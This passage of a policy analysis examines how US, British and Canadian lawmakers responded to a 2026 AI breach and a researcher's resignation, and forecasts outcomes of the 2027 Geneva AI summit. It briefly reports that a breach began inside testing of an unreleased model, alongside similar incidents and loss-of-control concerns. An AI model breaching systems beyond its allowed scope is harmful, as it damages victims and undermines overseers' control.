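| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | In committee |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation | Warning | – |
| 8–16 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Speech | No federal law has followed |
| By mid-September | California's governor signs two laws on checking AI | Binding rule | Main deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029 |
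| 29 September | The White House announces an Accord with AI companies | Voluntary pledge | Companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| 19 November | 26 House members found an AI safety caucus | Speech | The caucus has no legal powers |

The only binding rules in the table are two California laws, which were not a response to the breach because legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The incidents may have made the governor more willing to sign. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut their models down.

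The AI Kill Switch Act would impose a similar requirement nationally. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not have applied to the breach that preceded it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written most of it with other dangers in mind. That would fit Kingdon's argument that policy proposals often exist before the problems they are attached to.

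The Accord is the main federal result so far. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors come first, and standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

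Vice President JD Vance used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Nineteen months earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The administration now asked companies for safety promises but still did not want a law.

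### Why did a resignation get a bigger response than the breach?

Many more members of Congress spoke up after the resignation than after the breach, although the breach did real harm and the resignation only added a warning. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation into the breach on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed it but only two days after Coxon's post, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

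The delay was partly because Congress spends most of August away from Washington. The breach was also hard to picture. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on AI risk, told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story. Coxon's claim, by contrast, needed no technical explanation, and he had given up money to make it.

The breach comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and harmful, whereas Coxon chose when to speak. But the two probably reinforced each other. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 16 September about "warning shots", and *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions both the attack and the later warnings. When the safety caucus began two months later, its founders cited the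 breach and Anthropic's similar incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Perhaps the resignation got members' attention, and the incidents gave them a more concrete reason to keep working on the subject.

Some of the September activity began before Coxon resigned. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). That same day, OpenAI released a new model that its president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

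### The leaders who were not alarmed

The Republican leaders who decided what Congress voted on showed little urgency. The House of Representatives had only four working days left before the November election. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax" two weeks before the Accord. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, despite heavy news coverage of it.

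Some members thought the warnings discredited the people who made them. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject, which suggests that politicians can back a new institution without being very worried themselves.

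House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called on lawmakers to "act urgently" on 13 September (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). But his party was in the minority, and many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue to take up in 2027.

The best chance of a quick law was in the Senate, where it faded within three weeks. On 10 September, senators from both parties hoped to introduce a safety bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 16 September, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. People close to the talks said the bill was largely motivated by Coxon's resignation,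 but it built on one that two of the senators had got through committee in the previous Congress.

One obstacle to federal legislation is disagreement over whether it should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent safety reviews and incident reports, but as introduced it would also stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Lieu would reject a bill that did this. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, published an outline that would let states keep more protective rules, but she has not yet published bill text.

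After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress settled the same argument about oil by letting states keep stricter rules. The events of 2026 have not yet had that effect, partly because many Republicans fear that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated AI.

### Briefings in Britain and Canada

In Britain, a growing number of politicians were expressing concern before the breach, probably largely because of direct briefings. The campaign group ControlAI met more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, about 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Yet one in three agreed to support a public statement that acknowledged a risk of human extinction and called for regulation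 of the most advanced systems.

García Martínez led these briefings and has reason to see them as a success. The members had agreed to meet, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and signing is an easy step for a politician. Still, it is striking that one in three signed after a 45-minute conversation.

More than 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign by 30 July 2026, according to Ahmed. That is fewer than one in ten of those eligible, and most had probably signed up before OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier. Britain's new prime minister had also just given an AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, but that may reflect economic ambition as much as fear, since Berger herself wanted more investment in British AI as well as limits on superintelligence.

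In Canada, a single ControlAI campaigner used much the same method. By mid-2026, MPs from several parties had signed a statement on the risk, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence had followed. This too depended more on persistence than on a dramatic event, although the campaigner could cite a growing list of warnings from the industry.

The briefings also show how a summit can indirectly help campaigners persuade legislators who have never been to one. García Martínez advises campaigners to quote recognised authorities. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Another is a speech that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which he cited the Report and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

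### How do these events compare with the summits?

Summits brought together ministers, officials and company executives, while the breach and the resignation mainly stirred legislators. A fair comparison would require counting how often members of Congress raised AI risk in the weeks after each summit and each incident, but no such count seems to exist.

Membership of congressional groups is a rougher comparison, and it only slightly favours the incidents. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, House leaders created an AI task force with 24 members, half from each party. The caucus of November 2026 has 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Its members chose to join a group devoted to safety, which is a better sign of concern than being appointed to a task force on AI in general, and the Republicans joined despite the White House's opposition to regulation. But 26 is only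 6% of the House, and earlier groups achieved little. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News.

The Accord is easier to compare with the summits, because it resembles the promises companies made in Seoul. It is stronger than those promises, since an outside auditor can check a company's claims. It also has a task force that meets the companies and sets deadlines, whereas the later summits did not require companies to account for their promises. But it includes only six American companies, and it depends on a White House that could lose interest. The White House pandemic offices created after Ebola and COVID-19 did not last long under a new president.

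Even the rise in speech is hard to attribute to the incidents alone. AI was improving fast, so members could have become more worried without any breach. Campaigners had been briefing legislators for years, and by September OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for safety legislation. The election gave politicians another reason to speak. In polling that the caucus's founders cited, more than half of American voters considered AI a major issue, and Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* that Democrats leaned on scepticism about AI to win.

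Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027, have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres and government surveillance, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The last three could crowd out loss of control. A special committee on AI would give that risk a permanent place on the agenda. In November the committee was still only a proposal, which the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urged Congress to adopt. Some members of existing committees do not want to share their authority. On 1 December a subcommittee of the outgoing House held a hearing on how AI is "Improving American Lives", according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

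Political attention has already lasted longer than newspapers' extra coverage of a climate conference. The safety caucus formed ten weeks after Coxon resigned, and on 4 December Democrats were still arguing that AI's rapid growth demanded action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). But a few months is too short a period to distinguish a lasting shift from a slow decline, particularly with an election in the middle. It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of a federal law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the same interval after the Hugging Face breach would end in December 2027.

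## What does the record predict for the Geneva AI summit of 2027?

Past events suggest that most news coverage of the Geneva summit will be gone within five weeks. The summit will probably put the word "safety" back into the official text, but it is unlikely to produce a new institution or a binding rule within two years. Either would be more likely if governments gave the summit series a permanent staff and a date for reporting on their promises, but Switzerland's published plans include neither.

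### What Switzerland has planned

The fifth summit in the series will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government also wants partnerships that have an effect after the summit, and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to bring this about. But in September Albert Rösti, the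 minister whose department leads the preparations, said the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, less than a tenth of the British AI institute's yearly budget. Most of the money comes from existing budgets, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). This sum may be enough for a good two-day meeting, but it would not pay for years of follow-up.

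Rösti announced the date at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held at Palexpo in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit. The UN has not authorised any Dialogue sessions after that, although its scientific panel on AI has a three-year remit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The Geneva summit could therefore have a new UN report to discuss. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the summits might have to take over some of its work.

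Some Swiss politicians want a more ambitious summit. Members of every political group in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). In November the government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Andrey, a member of the council, insists in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit must end with more than a nice group photo.

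### Four conditions in twelve past cases

Four conditions might explain why some focal events had more lasting effects than others: a permanent body with its own budget to take up the work, a fixed date for reporting back, an organised group that keeps pressing for action, and a harm that people can still see after the event. The table compares twelve events on these conditions. The yes and no entries are the author's judgement. The last column shows whether a rule or funded body that came out of the event was still working about ten years later.

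| Event | Permanent body | Reporting date | Organised constituency | Visible harm | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes: hotline and test ban |
| Earth Day, 1970 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No: only local attitudes |
| Stockholm conference, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: UNEP |
| *The Day After*, 1983 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rio summit, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: two conventions |
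| Johannesburg summit, 2002 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No: mostly national strategies |
| SARS, 2002–2004 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes: health regulations |
| Flu pandemic, 2009 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes: a stronger treaty |
| Conferences on nuclear weapons' effects, 2013–2014 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: a ban without nuclear-armed members |
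| Ebola, 2014–2016 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: WHO emergencies programme |
| Paris climate conference, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: five-yearly pledges |
| Geneva summit, as planned | No | No | Yes | Unclear | – |

In nine of the twelve cases, the event either had both a permanent body and a lasting effect or had neither. A reporting date also matches the outcome in nine. An organised constituency matches it in six and a visible harm in five, about as often as expected by chance.

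All four events that had both a permanent body and a reporting date left something that lasted. Three of the four with only one of these did too. Of the four with neither, only the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Geneva would currently belong to this last group, and the missile crisis gives little reason for optimism about it, because the leaders involved had just come close to nuclear war.

The pattern is weaker than it looks, because eight of the twelve events had a lasting result, so always guessing "yes" would be right eight times. Some entries could also be judged differently. Stockholm counts as having a permanent body only because it led to UNEP, which is also its lasting result. Johannesburg counts as having none because it founded nothing, although a UN commission from Rio already existed to follow it up. If both entries changed, having a permanent body would match the outcome in only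 seven cases, one fewer than always guessing "yes".

Such patterns also arise easily by chance. If coin tosses decided each entry for a condition, the condition would match the outcome in at least nine of twelve cases about 7% of the time. The chance of at least one match that good would be 26% with four such conditions and 78% with twenty. The four conditions here were chosen with the outcomes already known. Most of the events are also famous, so the table probably exaggerates how often events have any lasting effect.

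### Predictions that anyone can check

The table's small sample is a reason to rely more on narrower evidence, such as how quickly newspapers stop covering a conference and how many companies kept their last promise. The predictions below date from early December 2026.

| Check on | Prediction | Probability (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2027 | The main Geneva declaration contains the word "safe" or "safety" | 85–95% |
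| 22 June 2027 | The declaration names catastrophic harm or loss of human control as a risk | 30–45% |
| 1 August 2027 | In the week from 26 July, leading newspapers outside Switzerland publish less than a fifth as many articles mentioning the summit as in the week from 21 June | 85–95% |
| 22 August 2027 | Swiss newspapers' coverage of AI risk in the previous four weeks, divided by Austrian newspapers' coverage, is less than 20% above its April level | 75–85% |
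| 22 December 2027 | EU heads of government have mentioned severe risks from AI in the conclusions of a regular autumn meeting | 25–40% |
| 22 December 2027 | Those conclusions mention the Geneva summit | 5–15% |
| 22 June 2029 | The summit series has a permanent secretariat with its own budget | 10–20% |
| 22 June 2029 | The organisers of a later summit have published an account of which Geneva promises governments and companies kept | 20–35% |
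| 22 June 2029 | The British AI institute's yearly budget is higher than in 2025 after inflation | 65–80% |
| 22 June 2029 | A US federal law imposes binding safety duties on frontier developers | 30–45% |
| 22 June 2029 | A treaty limiting frontier AI binds both the United States and China | 1–3% |
| Deadline of any dated company pledge made in Geneva | Fewer than two-thirds of the signatories have fully met it | 70–85% |

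German newspapers' extra coverage of climate conferences seems to halve every week or two after the closing session. At that rate, 3% to 18% of it would remain after five weeks. Coverage of a two-day summit may fade faster, since G7 summits affected climate coverage for only a week.

But a count of articles about the summit cannot show whether it lastingly raised coverage of the wider subject. The comparison between Swiss and Austrian newspapers is meant to test this, because a new AI incident should raise coverage in both countries, while the summit should matter more in its host country. The comparison would miss a lasting effect that was equally strong in both. The UN's AI for Good summit will take place alongside the Geneva summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, so a simple before-and-after count also couldn't separate the effects of the two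 events.

The word "safety" should return to the summit's text because safe use is part of one of the host's priorities. Stronger language is less likely because Switzerland wants many countries to sign, though the incidents of 2026 make it harder to leave out. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. If that is right, the United States could sign a text with alarming language as long as it required nothing. The EU's leaders will probably discuss AI that autumn whatever happens in Geneva, so they are more likely to mention severe risks than the summit.

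Four summits have produced no permanent secretariat, and no host is known after 2028. No one at the later summits was asked to account for earlier promises. More money for AI testing and an American AI law are more likely than a secretariat, but they would mostly result from better AI models, new incidents and domestic politics. They should not count as successes for Geneva unless officials' records link them to the summit. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, President Trump can veto an AI bill until January 2029.

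The best evidence on company conduct comes from the promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. According to one count in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six of 16 companies (38%) had fully met their commitments soon after the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had a proper framework. The two counts use different standards, but in both cases fewer than two-thirds of companies succeeded.

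Experts who have commented also expect little international agreement. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written in the week of the New Delhi summit, called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". In July, participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Neither source gives probabilities, so they support a low probability for a treaty but not the exact figure. The Chatham House paper also predates that summer's incidents, which may have made some agreement slightly more likely.

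### Is AI too different for these comparisons?

AI changes much faster than the dangers in the table. Tanner and colleagues write that, according to the UN's scientific panel, the capacity of AI agents for software tasks is doubling about every four to seven months. If this continues, that capacity will multiply by 5 to 16 between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, and by 11 to 64 in the two years after Geneva. This should raise leaders' concern by continually giving them new reasons to worry. But it also makes detailed promises less likely to last, since a risk threshold that governments agree on in June could be out of date by winter. A permanent body that can revise the rules is therefore more useful for AI than it was for, say, the ozone layer.

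New incidents should also keep concern high. If the temporary spike in the earlier invented example came every ten weeks, the topic would average 20 mentions a week instead of its usual 10 for as long as the incidents continued. Governments would have repeated chances to pass laws. However, people might get used to such news, and it would be very hard to tell how much of the concern came from the Geneva summit.

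Because a small number of companies control the technology, promises are easier to arrange but binding rules are harder. A pledge can cover most of the frontier if a few companies agree, much as the test ban needed the agreement of only three governments. But these companies also have money, expertise and access to leaders, which could help them resist binding rules. In June 2026 France invited AI executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lunch with the leaders of the G7. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that critics had already complained of "corporate capture" in New Delhi.

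Most countries at the summit will have no leading AI company to regulate. Their leaders may worry more about losing access to American models, especially since the United States imposed export controls on some of those models in 2026. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme of an official pre-summit event, describes dependence on American and Chinese AI as an urgent problem. Concern about dependence pushes the agenda towards investment and away from restraint.

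Rivalry is the strongest reason to expect less from Geneva than from past summits. In the summer of 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI that favoured growth, while 29 signed an agreement to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The test ban shows that rivals can limit a dangerous technology, but it left out underground tests, which were hard to check. Checking what a rival is training in a data centre would be at least as hard. Governments might still share information about incidents, because that need not slow either side down.

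These differences make concern about AI more likely to last than concern about most of the dangers in the table was, but a summit is less likely to be the reason, and governments are less likely to agree on limits at one.

### Would the proposed reforms help?

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues argued that the summit series' informal structure, host-driven agendas and improvised secretariat limit its long-term effect on policy. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* makes a similar criticism. Velasco and colleagues repeated four reforms they had proposed before the Paris summit: a more durable secretariat, technical meetings, coordinated agendas and two tracks for participants.

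The secretariat comes closest to meeting the table's first condition. In the original memo, Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by each host. The team would keep track of what governments had promised, but it would depend on the hosts unless it had its own funding. That funding may be difficult to get. Governments usually sign a treaty or found an organisation first, and its secretariat then runs the summits, as happened with the climate convention. The AI summits began without either, so governments would have to negotiate a budget and a mandate for a series of summits that is already under way.

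Technical meetings between summits could meet the second condition, because officials would use them partly to check progress on earlier promises. This is probably the easiest reform to start with, since it needs only a date and a list of promises. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has already committed itself to some of this work in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, where it says it will track progress on past and future summit promises. But outsiders also tracked the Seoul commitments and could not make anyone report back, whereas leaders had to do so at the Nuclear Security Summits.

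The table has no evidence for or against coordinated agendas, a proposal under which the previous, current and next hosts would agree on a plan covering several summits. Informal cooperation of this kind has begun. The Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reports that the Swiss president has called India a key partner for Geneva. He has also said that Switzerland will work with the United Arab Emirates. A shared plan might have kept the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul on the agenda in Paris. But each host would still decide its own summit's results, so France could still have dropped them.

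The two-track proposal would let a core group work on the governance of advanced AI while a much wider group discussed its benefits for the public. This fits the record of the series so far, since the smaller summits produced the most specific promises. It may also suit many governments outside the core. Tanner and colleagues report that, in written submissions before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

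Choosing the core group would be awkward, though. The original memo suggested 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU. Leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Switzerland was not on the list, and since only core members could bid to host, it could not have hosted the 2027 summit, even though the memo also recommends neutral venues.

If governments created a funded secretariat and set a reporting date by the end of 2028, the chance of a published account of the Geneva promises by June 2029 would rise from 20–35% to perhaps 60–75%, in the author's judgement. Only part of that rise would be due to the reforms. Velasco and colleagues consider sustained political commitment more important than any particular design, and governments willing to pay for a secretariat would probably be more willing to keep their promises even without one.
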